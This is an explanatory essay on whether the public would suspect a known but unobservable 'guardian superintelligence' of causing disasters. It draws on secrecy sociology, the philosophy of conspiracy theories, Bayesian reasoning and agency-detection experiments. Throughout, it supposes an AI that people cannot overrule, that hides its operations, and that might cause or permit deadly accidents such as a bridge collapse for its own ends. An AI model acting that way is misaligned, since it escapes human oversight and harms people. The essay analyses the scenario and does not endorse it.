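# Would people blame a guardian superintelligence they know exists but cannot see at work?

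## What is a guardian that is known to exist but acts unseen?

A guardian superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system, far more capable than any person or institution, that steers events to protect humanity and that people cannot overrule. Such a system could conceal its existence, act in full public view, or let everyone know it exists while keeping its daily actions hidden. Under the third arrangement, people would at least know who holds power over them, but they might start to suspect it of causing every misfortune. No such guardian exists, so the evidence on that risk comes from experiments, research on blame and conspiracy belief, and the history of other powers that people knew about but could not observe.

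In a world with a guardian of this middle kind, a road bridge might collapse and kill forty people. Engineers might find a corroded cable, but they could conclude less from it than they could today. The guardian may have played no part. It may have weakened the cable, say to stop a lorry whose cargo would have killed far more people. It may have foreseen the failure and let it happen, because a rescue would have revealed one of its methods to someone dangerous. Or it may have tried to save the bridge and failed. The cable could look the same in each case, and families who asked which it was would get no answer.

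### The three arrangements

| Arrangement | What the public knows about the guardian | What the public can learn about the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden guardian | Nothing, not even that it exists | The cable corroded |
| Acknowledged guardian | It exists and protects humanity; its individual operations are secret | The cable corroded, and the guardian may or may not have had a hand in it |
| Open guardian | It exists, and its operations are public | The cable corroded, and the guardian's record shows what it did or declined to do |

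People under an acknowledged guardian know more of the truth than people under a hidden one, but they can explain less. When the guardian is hidden, the corroded cable looks like a complete explanation, even if it is false. When the guardian is acknowledged, everyone knows that the explanation might be incomplete, and no further inquiry can complete it. An open guardian's record would in principle supply the missing information, but it might list more operations than anyone could read, and it would not show what would have happened without them.

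The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) describes twelve possible futures with advanced AI, two of which involve systems similar to these. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), written for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the risks of AI, summarizes them. In the "Protector God" scenario, an almost omniscient and omnipotent AI makes people as happy as it can. It intervenes only in ways that preserve their feeling of controlling their own destiny, and it hides well enough that many of them doubt it exists. In the "Benevolent Dictator" scenario, everybody knows that the AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people think this is a good thing.

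The Protector God falls between a hidden and an acknowledged guardian, and doubt about its existence helps protect it from blame. Anyone who blames it for the bridge must first persuade the neighbours that it exists. An acknowledged guardian lacks that protection. The Benevolent Dictator is more open, because people can obey strict rules only if they know them, though some of the decisions behind the rules could still be secret. Neither scenario quite fits a guardian that everyone agrees exists but whose actions can't be checked.

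### Known secrets and unknown ones

Sociologists and lawyers distinguished hiding that something exists from hiding details about it long before anyone applied the distinction to machines. In *The Sociology of Secrecy*, the German sociologist Georg Simmel (1906) contrasted secret societies whose existence outsiders do not suspect, such as a band of conspirators who otherwise lead ordinary lives, with groups like the Freemasons, which everyone knows exist but which keep their membership, purposes or rules secret. He argued that total concealment protects a group better, because anything outsiders know gives them a point of attack. But the first discovery very often destroys a society that nobody was supposed to know about, while a known society has planned for some publicity from the start and can survive further betrayals.

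By that reasoning an acknowledged guardian is more stable, since nobody can expose what everybody already knows exists. The drawback is how people treat something they only partly know. Simmel thought that they swing between ignoring the unknown and inflating it into "gigantic dangers and horrors", and that a secret society therefore seems dangerous simply because it is secret. His example was the Orangemen, whose societies organised in early nineteenth-century England to suppress Catholicism. They avoided public discussion and worked through private correspondence, and observers concluded that men who would not appeal to public opinion must be planning to use force. Simmel also described the common mistake of believing that whatever is secret must be important.

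These are an essayist's observations, supported by historical illustrations rather than measurements, and not all of them suggest that people would blame a guardian. One of the two reactions Simmel described is indifference. He also noticed that secrecy can make responsibility disappear. The standing committees of the American House of Representatives did their real work behind closed doors, so the public could not hold any particular member accountable for it. Secrecy would give a guardian little of this protection. The committees were hard to blame because any of their many members might have been responsible, whereas a guardian would be the only suspect.

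The legal version of the distinction is more exact. Kim Lane Scheppele, a sociologist writing in 1988 about private disputes, called a secret shallow if the person kept in the dark knows or suspects that something is being hidden, and deep if she does not. If an employee knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her performance but doesn't know what he said, the secret is shallow. If she has no idea that the meeting took place, it is deep. The difference matters because she can decide whether to investigate only if she knows or suspects that there is a secret.

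*Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) applied the idea to governments and replaced the two categories with a continuum. A state secret's depth depends on how many people know that something is being withheld, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and how early they learn it. A secret known only to a small group of like-minded officials is very deep. If lawyers from another department hear of it, the secret becomes shallower even though the public has learned nothing, because people with different duties can now object.

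A guardian whose existence is hidden would be about as deep a secret as possible. An acknowledged guardian's operations look like a shallow secret, because people know that the operations happen and are kept from view. But Pozen points out that a secret's depth depends on how broadly it is described. The atomic bomb programme was a shallow secret in that Americans in the Second World War expected their government to develop weapons secretly, but a deep one in that hardly anyone outside a circle of experts could have expected a nuclear weapon. People living with an acknowledged guardian might likewise assume that it quietly stops epidemics and have no idea that it also decides elections or brings down bridges. The description "its operations are secret" covers all of these, but only the work on epidemics would be a shallow secret in the full sense.

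The guardian also differs from a government with a shallow secret in a way that probably makes its position worse. In Pozen's definition, citizens who face a shallow secret can estimate to some extent what it contains. Political theorists who favour shallow secrets over deep ones add that citizens can challenge the people who keep them and demand disclosure. But an ordinary person's estimate of what a superintelligence is doing would be very unreliable, and nobody can compel a guardian to disclose anything.

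A guardian would need a reason to keep its operations secret despite all this, and Pozen's defence of some deep secrets suggests a few. Some policies fail once people know of them even in outline. Adversaries can work out how a system operates from harmless-looking fragments, so a full public record of averted attacks might teach the next attacker what to avoid. Health officials who have found a new virus may fear a panic if they announce it before they know how it spreads. The Protector God instead keeps its work secret so that people can feel their lives are their own.

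The same article briefly describes the mechanism behind the worry about the bridge. Pozen imagines a CIA plot to kill a foreign prime minister. If outsiders learned, even in general terms, that some covert scheme existed, they would be on notice and would interpret suspicious events abroad differently. An acknowledged guardian puts the whole world on notice permanently, about every kind of event.

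### Conspiracy theories about an actor that really exists

From here on, a conspiracy theory means an explanation that attributes an event to the secret action of a powerful actor or group. "The guardian brought down the bridge" is an example, and someone who accepts it holds a conspiracy belief. Conspiracy mentality is a person's general readiness to accept such explanations, whatever their subject.

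The definition differs from the usual ones in two ways, because a guardian is a single actor and, if it works as intended, it means well. *What Are Conspiracy Theories?* (Douglas and Sutton, 2023) describes conspiracy theories as allegations that two or more actors have secretly coordinated to achieve an outcome that is of public interest and not widely known. *What is so special about conspiracy theories?* (Nera and Schöpfer, 2023) finds four features in the definitions that psychologists commonly use: a group acts, and it does so on purpose, in secret, and with intent to harm others. Read strictly, these definitions would exclude an accusation against a guardian. Widening them to cover a lone actor seems reasonable, because such theories interest people for the secret power involved rather than the number of plotters. But the wider definitions no longer imply that someone else knows the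 secret and could reveal it. Simmel repeated the old saying that a secret which two people know is no longer a secret, and a guardian that acts alone has no accomplice who might talk.

The other departure concerns truth. In everyday speech, to call something a conspiracy theory is to dismiss it, and some scholars build that dismissal into their definitions. *Latent Profile Analysis of Generic Conspiracy Beliefs* quotes one definition of a conspiracy theory as an "unverified and relatively implausible allegation of conspiracy". Douglas and Sutton are more careful, holding that a given conspiracy theory need not be false, but that conspiracy theories as a group are more likely to be false than other kinds of belief. Many psychologists take no position on whether conspiracy theories are true.

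Nera and Schöpfer also leave the question of truth open, but they object that the common definitions are too broad because they count every explanation that involves a conspiracy. Those definitions include claims that historians and investigators accept, such as that Al Qaeda carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001 and that a group of conspirators killed Julius Caesar. They propose to reserve the term for claims that the public is being pervasively lied to so that some group can pursue a harmful and self-serving agenda. The objection is fair in today's world, where authorities who accept one plot and reject another can usually point to evidence. In the bridge case, however, the engineers can confirm the corrosion but can't rule out that the guardian was involved, so nobody can tell the sound accusations from the unsound. The proposed definition also requires a claim of pervasive lying,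 whereas an acknowledged guardian could keep its actions hidden just by declining to answer.

Assuming that such theories are false would therefore beg the question, because some of them would be true. How many depends on the intervention rate, the share of events of a given kind that the guardian caused. Suppose it caused one serious bridge collapse in a thousand. A person who blamed it for all thousand would be wrong 999 times, while a person who never blamed it would be wrong once. Neither would know the rate or be able to find out which collapse it caused. The rate would also vary with the guardian's purpose. Another of Tegmark's futures, the "Gatekeeper", has an AI that interferes only as much as it must to prevent a rival superintelligence, and such a system would have little reason to interfere with bridges.

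Blame for omission, meaning blame for failing to prevent a harm rather than for causing it, does not depend on the intervention rate. If the guardian could have saved the bridge and did not, people are correct to say that it let forty people die, but whether it had a good enough reason is still open. It is a separate question whether a person in that position would be unreasonable to suspect the guardian of more than this.

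The way researchers measure conspiracy mentality raises a separate difficulty. They ask people how far they agree with a set of statements. Some statements name a particular plot, such as that the attack on the Twin Towers was a government conspiracy. *The common factor of conspiracy mentality* explains that agreement with these can mislead, because a person who says an election was stolen may be showing party loyalty as much as a general disposition to believe conspiracy theories. Researchers therefore also use general statements. *Measuring Individual Differences in Generic Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories Across Cultures* (Bruder et al., 2013) introduced one questionnaire of this kind, the Conspiracy Mentality Questionnaire. The case for a general disposition rests on the finding that people who accept one conspiracy theory tend to accept others, even contradictory ones. For example, people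 who think Princess Diana faked her own death are also more likely to think she was murdered.

All eight studies in *Emotional pathways linking relative deprivation experiences to conspiracy beliefs* used this questionnaire. For one item, people rate from 0 ("certainly not") to 10 ("sure") whether many very important things happen that the public never hears about. In a world with an acknowledged guardian, the correct answer is 10. The questionnaire is supposed to detect the worldview that "the fate of the world is determined by plans hatched in secret", but that would be common knowledge there, so a calm, well-informed citizen would score as high as a fanatic.

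This limits how much present-day research can help. Douglas and Sutton report that conspiracy belief is correlated with mistrust, paranoia and feelings of powerlessness. Those correlations come from people who hold the worldview even though most authorities deny it, so we may learn little from them about a public that holds it because the authorities have confirmed it.

### Two claims that need different evidence

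The worry about an acknowledged guardian combines two claims, and an argument for one of them is easily taken as an argument for both.

The claim that people would blame the guardian for everything is too strong if taken literally, since somebody will always attribute a collapse to rust. A weaker version can be tested. It says that people would attribute many more misfortunes to the guardian than its intervention rate warrants, and that ordinary people would do this too, not only the minority with a strong conspiracy mentality. Attribution here means a person's judgement of who or what caused an event.

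The other claim is that an acknowledged guardian would do more harm through this suspicion than a hidden or an open guardian would do in its own way. This could be false even if the claim about blame is true. Pozen suggests, while marking the point as speculative, that deep secrets do no direct harm to trust while they stay deep but cause more outrage when they come out, because people had no warning. A society that grumbles for decades about an acknowledged guardian might therefore be better off than one that suddenly discovers a hidden guardian. The comparative claim could also be true even if blame is fairly mild, provided that a hidden guardian would never be discovered and an open one would attract little resentment for what it visibly did.

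Comparisons of this sort are hard to test even in the case of governments. A researcher would have to measure how deep each secret was and how well each policy turned out, then estimate what would have happened under more or less secrecy. Pozen adds that scholars can study a deep secret only after it has emerged, and can never be sure how it compares with those that remain unknown. This matters for a hidden guardian because the historical record contains only the hidden powers whose concealment failed, and so may well make concealment look more fragile than it is.

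## Is it unreasonable to suspect a hidden actor that really exists?

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether believing conspiracy theories is always a mistake or only when the theories are false. Many of the arguments against such theories rest on the claim that no group of people is powerful, competent and discreet enough to do what the theories allege. A guardian would be all three, so someone who suspects it of bringing down a bridge may not be making the mistake those philosophers had in mind.

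### Popper and the gods of Homer

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, the philosopher Karl Popper attacked what he called "the conspiracy theory of society", the view that explaining a social phenomenon means finding the people who wanted it and conspired to bring it about. On this view, somebody planned every war and slump. Popper considered it a secular version of a religious belief. In Homer, the gods' scheming decides what happens in the Trojan War, and Popper thought that people who no longer believe in such gods put powerful men and groups in their place.

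Popper accepted that people conspire, but he objected that few conspiracies ultimately succeed, because few things turn out exactly as anyone intended. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that the job of social science is to explain the unforeseen consequences of deliberate actions.

These few pages drew little critical discussion until Pigden (1995), in *Popper Revisited or What Is Wrong with Conspiracy Theories?*, replied that the theory is false but that nobody believes it. Even people who see plots everywhere think that some events have other causes and that plotters need means. Those who believe in a conspiracy of Jewish bankers think the plotters control banks, and would not expect much from a few poor old men plotting in a Brooklyn bar. They must also think that plots can fail, since they organise counterplots to stop them. So we cannot judge a particular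 accusation by showing that Popper's grand theory is false. Some conspiracies do succeed. In 1688 English noblemen, army officers and the king's own daughter conspired with William of Orange, and James II lost his throne.

Pigden also used the comparison with Homer against Popper. The gods at Troy belong to factions that try to frustrate each other, and the outcome is not always what either side wanted. Under a theory modelled on them, people would suffer from failed plots as much as from successful ones.

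A single guardian fits Popper's description better than Homer's gods do, because it has no rival gods to contend with. Pigden complained that Popper's version of the theory gives conspirators godlike powers, but a guardian would have something close to them. Pigden's own account of why plans go wrong also assumes human planners, who act on beliefs that always leave something out. In 1870, for example, the King of Prussia sent a peaceable telegram that helped start a war with France because he had not foreseen that his minister Bismarck, who wanted the war, would tamper with the text. A superintelligence would presumably have foreseen the tampering.

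Popper's point that few events are planned can survive the existence of a guardian, which may attempt very little even if it achieves everything it attempts. Billions of people would still pursue their own aims and get in each other's way, and most slumps and traffic jams would still be nobody's design. But Popper believed this because he thought nobody *can* design such things. People living with a guardian would have to trust that it chooses not to, and they could not observe that choice. Events that the guardian foresees and permits are even harder to classify, because it could have stopped them although nobody planned them.

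Popper's critique does expose one mistake, which is to treat the number of deaths as evidence that someone intended them. This is a mistake however powerful the actor is. Forty deaths on a bridge are a reason to want an explanation, but not a reason to assume intent. The Byzantine historian Procopius made this mistake when he argued that the Emperor Justinian must have been a demon because his reign had killed so many people. Like a guardian, Justinian was real, known to everyone and very powerful, but Procopius blamed him for far more than he had intended, including the actions of his enemies. Pigden quotes Edward Gibbon's complaint about this reasoning: "error is confounded with guilt, accident with design".

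### Keeley and the growing number of liars

In *Of Conspiracy Theories* (1999), the American philosopher Brian Keeley asked what distinguishes conspiracy theories that nobody should believe from those that everybody should, such as the theory that Nixon's White House covered up the Watergate burglary. He concluded that no definition separates them, and that the difference appears only over time, as investigators fail to find proof of the bad theories and believers have to explain why.

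Keeley's main example is the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, which killed 168 people and for which a jury convicted Timothy McVeigh. Conspiracy theorists started from what Keeley calls errant data. Some of these are facts that the official account leaves unexplained, such as early news reports that a federal agency, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (BATF), had received a warning. Others seem to contradict the official account. For example, McVeigh fled in a car with no number plates, which seems too careless for a man capable of planning such an attack. One conspiracy theory is that the BATF knew about the plot, bungled its attempt to stop it, and framed McVeigh to hide the failure. This theory explains everything the official account does and the errant data too, which is why conspiracy theories always seem to explain more than their rivals.

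Keeley argues that unexplained details prove little by themselves. Witnesses misremember and reporters make mistakes, so some of the data about any event are false, and even the best theory should not fit all of them. The same reasoning applies to a guardian. If a sensor on the bridge went dead for four minutes before the collapse, the guardian might have disabled it, but sensors also fail before accidents that nobody caused. A competent guardian might well leave fewer unexplained details than an accident would.

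Keeley does not fault conspiracy theories for being impossible to refute. Unlike a physicist studying neutrinos, someone investigating Nixon had to consider that he might be trying to avoid detection. When the people under investigation are hiding something, investigators can reasonably suspect that they planted some of the contrary evidence.

Keeley objects that holding on to the theory requires more and more distrust. If the FBI investigates and reports no BATF plot, then the FBI must be part of the plot, and so must any reporters who find nothing. The conspiracy grows each time somebody fails to confirm it, and the believer has to distrust more of the institutions that supply nearly everything people know. Most of us believe that the platypus is a mammal because we trust others who have checked. Eventually the believer must either drop the theory or lose the grounds for believing anything.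 Keeley adds that big organisations leak, and it is hard to believe that no BATF employee in Oklahoma would have told even a lover or a relative about the plot.

None of this counts against suspecting a guardian that acts alone. The engineers who report a corroded cable, the journalists who quote them and the judge who closes the inquiry can all be honest. The suspicion requires at most one liar, or none if the guardian says nothing, and that number does not rise when a tenth inquiry finds nothing. The guardian also has no employees who might reveal the secret. Keeley's definition of a conspiracy excludes lone agents, and his main reason for rejecting a conspiracy theory does not apply to them either.

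His argument still counts against accusations that add human accomplices. People can believe the guardian brought down the bridge without assuming that anyone is dishonest. If they add that the inspectors are covering for it, they must also assume that dozens of inspectors, laboratory staff and officials are keeping quiet, which becomes less believable with each honest-looking inquiry. A public that distinguished between these accusations could suspect the guardian without turning on the engineers.

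A version of the argument also applies to the lone guardian, with doubts about evidence instead of doubts about people. Someone who dismisses the corroded cable because the guardian could have corroded it can dismiss the laboratory report and the photographs in the same way. Keeley cites the writer Robert Anton Wilson's point about Holocaust deniers, that a conspiracy that could deceive us about six million deaths could deceive us about anything. Someone who reasoned this way about the guardian would lose their grounds for every belief, including the belief that the guardian protects anyone. They would have to stop doubting somewhere, but it isn't obvious where. Holocaust deniers choose this boundless scepticism to save a theory from overwhelming evidence, whereas people under an acknowledged guardian would be led into it by a fact that everyone accepts.

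### Unlikely compared with what?

A simpler objection is that conspiracy theories have a low prior probability, meaning that a person should think them unlikely before considering the evidence in the particular case. If the prior is very low, it takes strong evidence to make the theory believable.

The philosopher M R. X. Dentith asks what conspiracy theories are supposed to be unlikely compared with. If the claim is that conspiracies are rare, history gives it little support. *When inferring to a conspiracy might be the best explanation* (Dentith, 2016) cites Kathryn Olmsted's history of a century of conspiracies run by the American government, and scandals such as Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, an accusation that people labelled a conspiracy theory. Also, if a theory stops being a conspiracy theory once officials accept it, the confirmed cases drop out of the count and the remaining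 ones look less credible than they should.

Someone might instead object that an innocent explanation is always more likely than a conspiratorial one, even if conspiracies are common. Pigden considers a version of this objection based on Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest hypothesis is usually the best. Suppose a man receives an anonymous letter saying that his wife, a civil rights worker, is having an affair. The simple explanation is that a malicious acquaintance wrote it and is telling the truth. But in the 1950s and 1960s the FBI's COINTELPRO programme harassed activists, and sometimes forged letters of exactly this kind. Pigden concludes that simplicity is no guide when someone with a known habit of conspiring might be involved. An acknowledged guardian is by definition such an actor, and it might be involved in anything.

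Dentith and Lee Basham, an American philosopher, are particularists. Particularists reject any general case against belief in conspiracy theories and judge each theory on its own evidence (Dentith 2016, *Treating Conspiracy Theories Seriously*). Basham complains that people use low priors to avoid investigating. Juha Räikkä and Basham (2018), in *Conspiracy Theory Phobia*, call it irrational to reject conspiracy theories without properly assessing the evidence offered for them. They see the same fault in people who are drawn to such theories from the start and accept them without adequate evidence. Particularism has critics, including Boudry (2022), in *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories*, but he too describes it as the dominant view among philosophers.

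Judging each case on its evidence is good advice when the evidence would differ depending on whether the accusation was true. The FBI's forgeries could be discovered because an organisation had planned them and people had carried them out. A particularist who examines the bridge would find a corroded cable whether or not the guardian was involved, so her verdict will depend almost entirely on her prior. She cannot set that prior by Dentith's method of looking at how often such things have happened, because nobody has a record of the guardian's interventions.

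She would also struggle to say what the guardian was trying to do. Pete Mandik, a critic of conspiracy theories, argues in *Shit Happens* (2007) that they explain events by someone's intentions in situations where competing intentions are especially hard to rule out. The same collapse could be explained by a guardian's wish to stop a lorry, delay a passenger or force the replacement of a hundred similar bridges.

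### How likely is it that the guardian caused one accident?

In *God as the Ultimate Conspiracy Theory* (2007), Keeley later compared conspiracy theories with supernatural explanations of events to defend agnosticism about God. Agnosticism also seems a natural response to the bridge, but an agnostic still has to decide how seriously to take the suspicion. That depends heavily on what she means by knowing nothing.

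Suppose she knows that the guardian exists and has no idea of its intervention rate. She treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. For each possible rate, the chance that the guardian caused a given accident is just that rate, so her overall figure is the average of all the rates:

∫₀¹ r dr = 1/2

She must therefore think it 50% likely that the guardian caused the collapse, or any other accident she hears about. She has no evidence that it causes half of all accidents, and the figure comes entirely from how she described her ignorance.

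Now suppose that nobody has announced a guardian, and she thinks there is one chance in a thousand that one exists. Her figure for the same collapse is 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005, or 0.05%. The announcement alone makes her suspicion a thousand times stronger, although she has learned nothing new about the bridge.

The better-informed person's estimate can be less accurate. If the guardian causes one collapse in a thousand, the person who doubts that it exists underestimates its share by a factor of two, and the person who knows that it exists overestimates it by a factor of 500.

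Auditors could correct this quickly. Suppose they check 100 accidents chosen at random, can recognise an intervention when they see one, and find that the guardian caused a single accident. For someone who began by treating all rates as equally likely, the chance that it caused the next accident is given by a formula of the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace:

(interventions found + 1) / (accidents checked + 2) = 2/102 ≈ 2%

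It is as if she had started with two imaginary accidents, one of them caused by the guardian, and then added the real ones. After a hundred real cases, the two imaginary ones have little effect.

People would know that the guardian's purpose is to protect them and that bridges rusted long before it existed, so they wouldn't consider a rate of 90% as likely as a rate of 1%. They would have good reason to start with a lower estimate, but no clear way to decide how much lower. One alternative is to treat each order of magnitude as equally likely, so that a rate between 1% and 10% is as probable as one between 0.01% and 0.1%. If the lowest possible rate is one in a million, this gives about 7% for a single accident. Lowering the limit to one in a billion gives about 5%, and people would have no basis for choosing between these limits. A more trusting person might start from a rate of one in a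 thousand and hold to it as firmly as if she had seen the records of 1,000 accidents.

| Starting assumption | Before an audit | After an audit finds 1 intervention in 100 accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Every rate is equally likely | 50% | 2% |
| Every order of magnitude down to one in a million is equally likely | 7% | 1% |
| The rate is about one in a thousand, held firmly | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The highest estimate is 500 times the lowest before the audit and about eleven times the lowest afterwards. If the auditors went on to check 10,000 accidents in total and found 100 interventions among them, the three estimates would be 1.0%, 1.0% and 0.9%. The audit results alone would then have brought people who began with very different opinions of the guardian into agreement about it.

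Without checks, this never happens, because a person should revise her estimate only if the evidence is more likely under some intervention rates than under others. If the collapses the guardian caused look just like those it didn't, another thousand collapses give none of the three people a reason to change her estimate. Each can accuse the others of prejudice, though none has made a logical error.

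Accident statistics would not settle how many accidents the guardian causes. Suppose a country had twenty bridge collapses a year before the guardian and still has twenty. If the guardian now causes half of them, it must also be preventing about ten others. That seems an odd way to protect people, and anyone who finds it too odd to believe has a reason to think the guardian causes few of the collapses. But a guardian might do this, for example by allowing or causing collapses on quiet roads and preventing them on busy ones. A fall to five collapses a year would be good evidence of protection, yet the guardian could still have caused none of the five or all of them. A sharp rise would be more suspicious, although it might only mean that the bridges were getting old.

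The arithmetic shows how much would depend on the guardian being able to permit an audit and still keep its methods secret, but not whether it could.

### Denials and faulty routers

Suppose the guardian announces that it had nothing to do with the bridge. How much a denial should reassure people depends on how likely the guardian was to issue it if guilty, compared with if innocent. In odds form:

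odds after the denial = odds before × (chance of a denial if it did it ÷ chance of a denial if it did not)

If the guardian would deny involvement whether or not it was involved, the chance of a denial is 1 in both cases, so the ratio of the two chances is 1. A denial then leaves suspicion unchanged, whether it started at 50% or 0.1%. Even a truthful denial cannot clear the guardian, because a guilty guardian would say the same thing.

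The guardian's denials would start to count as evidence if it sometimes admitted to intervening. Suppose people knew that it admits half of its interventions and denies the other half. It would then be half as likely to deny involvement when it had intervened as when it hadn't, so a denial would lower a 50% suspicion to 33%. But the admissions would reveal half of the operations it wanted to keep secret. A policy of never commenting would avoid lying, but it wouldn't reassure anyone, because the guardian would be silent whether or not it had intervened.

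The same formula corrects an inference often made about people under suspicion, that their denial is evidence of guilt. Keeley grants conspiracy theorists that, when someone is actively hiding the truth, they can treat evidence against their theory as support for it. This concedes too much when the evidence is a routine denial. The denial would make guilt more likely only if the guardian denied involvement more readily when guilty. If it always denies involvement, "of course it would say that" is a reason to ignore the denial, not to become more suspicious.

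Physical evidence becomes weaker in a similar way. Suppose a railway's signalling network fails and engineers trace the failure to a faulty router. This would normally be strong evidence against sabotage. Say, for illustration, that engineers find an ordinary fault after 90% of failures that nobody caused, and that human saboteurs manage to leave a convincing ordinary fault only 5% of the time. Someone who was 50% sure of sabotage before the fault was found should then be only about 5% sure.

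The drop depends on the saboteurs being bad at imitating accidents. If a guardian could produce convincing faults as often as chance does, a faulty router would be equally likely with or without its involvement, and the suspicion would stay at 50%. If it made sure that every failure it caused had an ordinary explanation, finding the faulty router would raise the suspicion slightly, to about 53%, because real accidents sometimes remain unexplained. A faulty router is evidence against a clumsy saboteur because the two are rival explanations, but it isn't evidence against a guardian that may have used the router to cause the failure.

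The engineers' finding would still be useful for replacing the router, and it would rule out human sabotage as far as it does now. But it could not answer the question people would most want to ask, and an official who offered it as an answer would look naive or evasive.

This reasoning applies to good luck as much as to bad. Someone who thinks it 50% likely that the guardian caused the collapse, because she knows nothing about its habits, should think it just as likely that the guardian was behind an inspector's decision to close a bridge an hour before the bridge fell. Given the guardian's purpose, she should suspect its involvement more in the rescue than in the disaster. So even if a fairly high level of suspicion can be reasonable, suspecting the guardian only when things go wrong is not. Experiments on how people detect unseen agents suggest how far people would apply their suspicion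 evenly.

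## Do people see an unseen agent's hand more readily in bad events than in good ones?

Most experiments that compare bad events with good ones find that people do. Adults attribute losses to an unseen agent more often than wins, and there is some evidence of a similar tendency in infants. But the pattern can reverse when people believe the agent is there to help them, so a guardian's reputation would matter as well as its presence.

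Agency detection is the perception that someone, rather than chance or mechanism, produced an event. Szymanek, Hohol and colleagues (2024) trace the term to the cognitive science of religion, where it covers things as different as recognising a moving body, hearing a voice and noticing a being in a virtual landscape. In some experiments, researchers tell people that an agent may be present and measure how often they then detect one. Other experiments compare good events with bad ones. Both kinds are relevant to a guardian superintelligence, because everyone would know it exists and it might be responsible for both rescues and disasters.

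### Learning that someone may be there

The psychologists Jesse Bering and Becky Parker (2006) had children aged three to nine guess which of two boxes held a ball. They told some children, but not the others, that an invisible woman called Princess Alice would let them know if they chose the wrong box. During two of the guesses, an experimenter secretly made a light go on and off or a picture fall. Among the children told about Princess Alice, only the oldest, who were about seven on average, reliably moved their hand to the other box and explained the event as a message, such as that she did it because they had picked the wrong one. The Dish's *Growing Into God* (2011), which passes on Bering's account of the experiment, quotes his view that children under seven are not yet mature enough to think superstitiously.

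It was reasonable for the older children to treat the falling picture as a message, because an adult had told them to expect signs and the picture fell when a sign would have been useful. They were also right that somebody had made it fall, though it was the experimenter. Children who had not heard of Princess Alice did not treat the same event as a message. The experiment did not test how children would explain a harmful event, since Princess Alice was kind and nothing worse happened than a fallen picture.

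Belief in Princess Alice could also change how children behaved. In *Princess Alice is watching you* (2011), a hidden camera filmed children aged five to six and eight to nine as they tried to follow the rules of a difficult task. Some were alone, some were watched by a real adult, and some had been told that Princess Alice was watching. Among this last group, how long children held out before cheating depended on whether they said they believed in her. A guardian's announcement would presumably also have less effect on people who doubted it.

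Adults respond to such information too. In *Agency detection in predictive minds*, Andersen, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2019) asked participants to report any beings they detected in a virtual forest. Those who thought they were very likely to meet someone were much more likely to report a being that was not there. The researchers registered their plan before collecting the data, so they are less likely to have picked out a chance result afterwards.

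Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026) tested the effect of expectation more precisely. They showed 74 people displays containing either a walking human figure or a scrambled version of human movement, partly hidden by one of four levels of visual noise. They told one group that 75% of the displays contained a walker and the other that 25% did, though the true figure was 50% for both. People who expected more walkers more often said they saw one, and the gap between the groups was widest when the noise was heaviest.

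Good reasoning would produce some gap like this. Someone who believes the 75% figure starts with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of a walker. If a blurred display then favours scrambled movement by 2 to 1, the odds are still 3 to 2 in favour of a walker, and she should answer "yes". Someone who believes the 25% figure starts with odds of 1 to 3. Even if the display favours a walker by 2 to 1, the odds rise only to 2 to 3, so he should answer "no". Both could be reasoning correctly from figures the experimenters made up. The noisier the display, the less it can correct the figure they started with.

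Evidence about a guardian, such as the corroded cable, would resemble the noisiest display. But the participants were trying to see a figure, whereas somebody who blames a guardian for a collapsed bridge infers a cause without seeing anyone. The children who interpreted the falling picture were doing something closer to that, though their game involved a few odd events in one room rather than every accident in a country.

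### An oversensitive detector?

An older theory attributes false detections more to how the human mind evolved than to what people have heard. In this theory, a mental mechanism called the "hyperactive agency detection device" is too quick to find agents because missing one used to be dangerous. Hamlin and Baron (2014), in *Agency Attribution in Infancy*, give the example of a green tube in the grass. Mistaking a snake for a hose could kill you, while the opposite mistake puts only your lawn at risk.

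If missing a snake is a hundred times as bad as jumping away from a hose, it is better to jump whenever the chance of a snake is above about 1%, even though most jumps will be unnecessary. It is less clear that this explains lasting beliefs, because someone who has jumped can look again and see that it was a hose. People who suspected a guardian could not check in this way.

There is evidence that people with more sensitive detectors believe more conspiracy theories. In 2015 the psychologists Rob Brotherton and Christopher French reported that people who tended to interpret ambiguous actions as deliberate also tended to score higher on conspiracy belief. In 2016 Karen Douglas and colleagues found that people who attributed agency and intention to inanimate objects agreed more with a range of conspiracy theories. In their data, this tendency statistically accounted for the link between lower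 education and conspiracy belief.

Both sets of findings are correlations, so they do not show that being quick to see intention causes conspiracy belief. People who already think that plotters control events could come to see intention everywhere. The studies also only compare people with each other, so they suggest who would be quicker to blame a guardian, but not how much anyone would blame it.

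The theory also does poorly when researchers try to trigger the detector. It predicts that frightened people will detect more agents, because failing to notice an agent is most harmful when there is danger. Szymanek (2024) notes that an account based on expectation makes a different prediction about feelings of threat. In six experiments with a total of 233 participants, frightening pictures, classical horror music and a scare in virtual reality did not make people falsely detect more human figures or see more intention in moving shapes. If anything, participants tended to assume that nobody was there.

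Research has also cast doubt on the related idea that people who feel they have lost control look for hidden patterns and plotters to make the world seem orderly again. Michiel van Elk and Paul Lodder reported in 2018 that experimentally reducing people's sense of control did not make them see more illusory patterns. In 2020, Ana Stojanov and Jamin Halberstadt combined the available experiments on control and conspiracy belief in a meta-analysis and found little support for a general effect.

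Fear may still make a difference despite these failures. With 233 people divided among six experiments, a small effect would be easy to miss, and horror music is a weak substitute for a disaster that kills forty people. Losing control for ten minutes in a laboratory is also unlike living permanently under a power that nobody can overrule. Still, frightening people has mostly failed to produce false detections, while changing what they expect has produced them.

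Andersen (2019) proposes that predictive coding explains the difference. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts sensory input and uses the errors to improve its predictions. When the senses are reliable, an error quickly corrects a false prediction that somebody is there. In fog or darkness the correction is weaker, and a person may go on perceiving the agent she expected. On this account, false detections come from ordinary perception combined with a mistaken expectation, rather than from a special mechanism biased towards detecting agents.

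If people see an unseen agent's hand mainly because they expect one, announcing the guardian's existence could raise suspicion across the whole population, including among people who have never believed a conspiracy theory. If an oversensitive detector were mainly responsible, suspicion would be greatest among people with the most sensitive detectors, and everyone else might carry on much as before. The evidence fits the expectation theory better, although no experiment has run for longer than a laboratory session or changed what a whole society believes.

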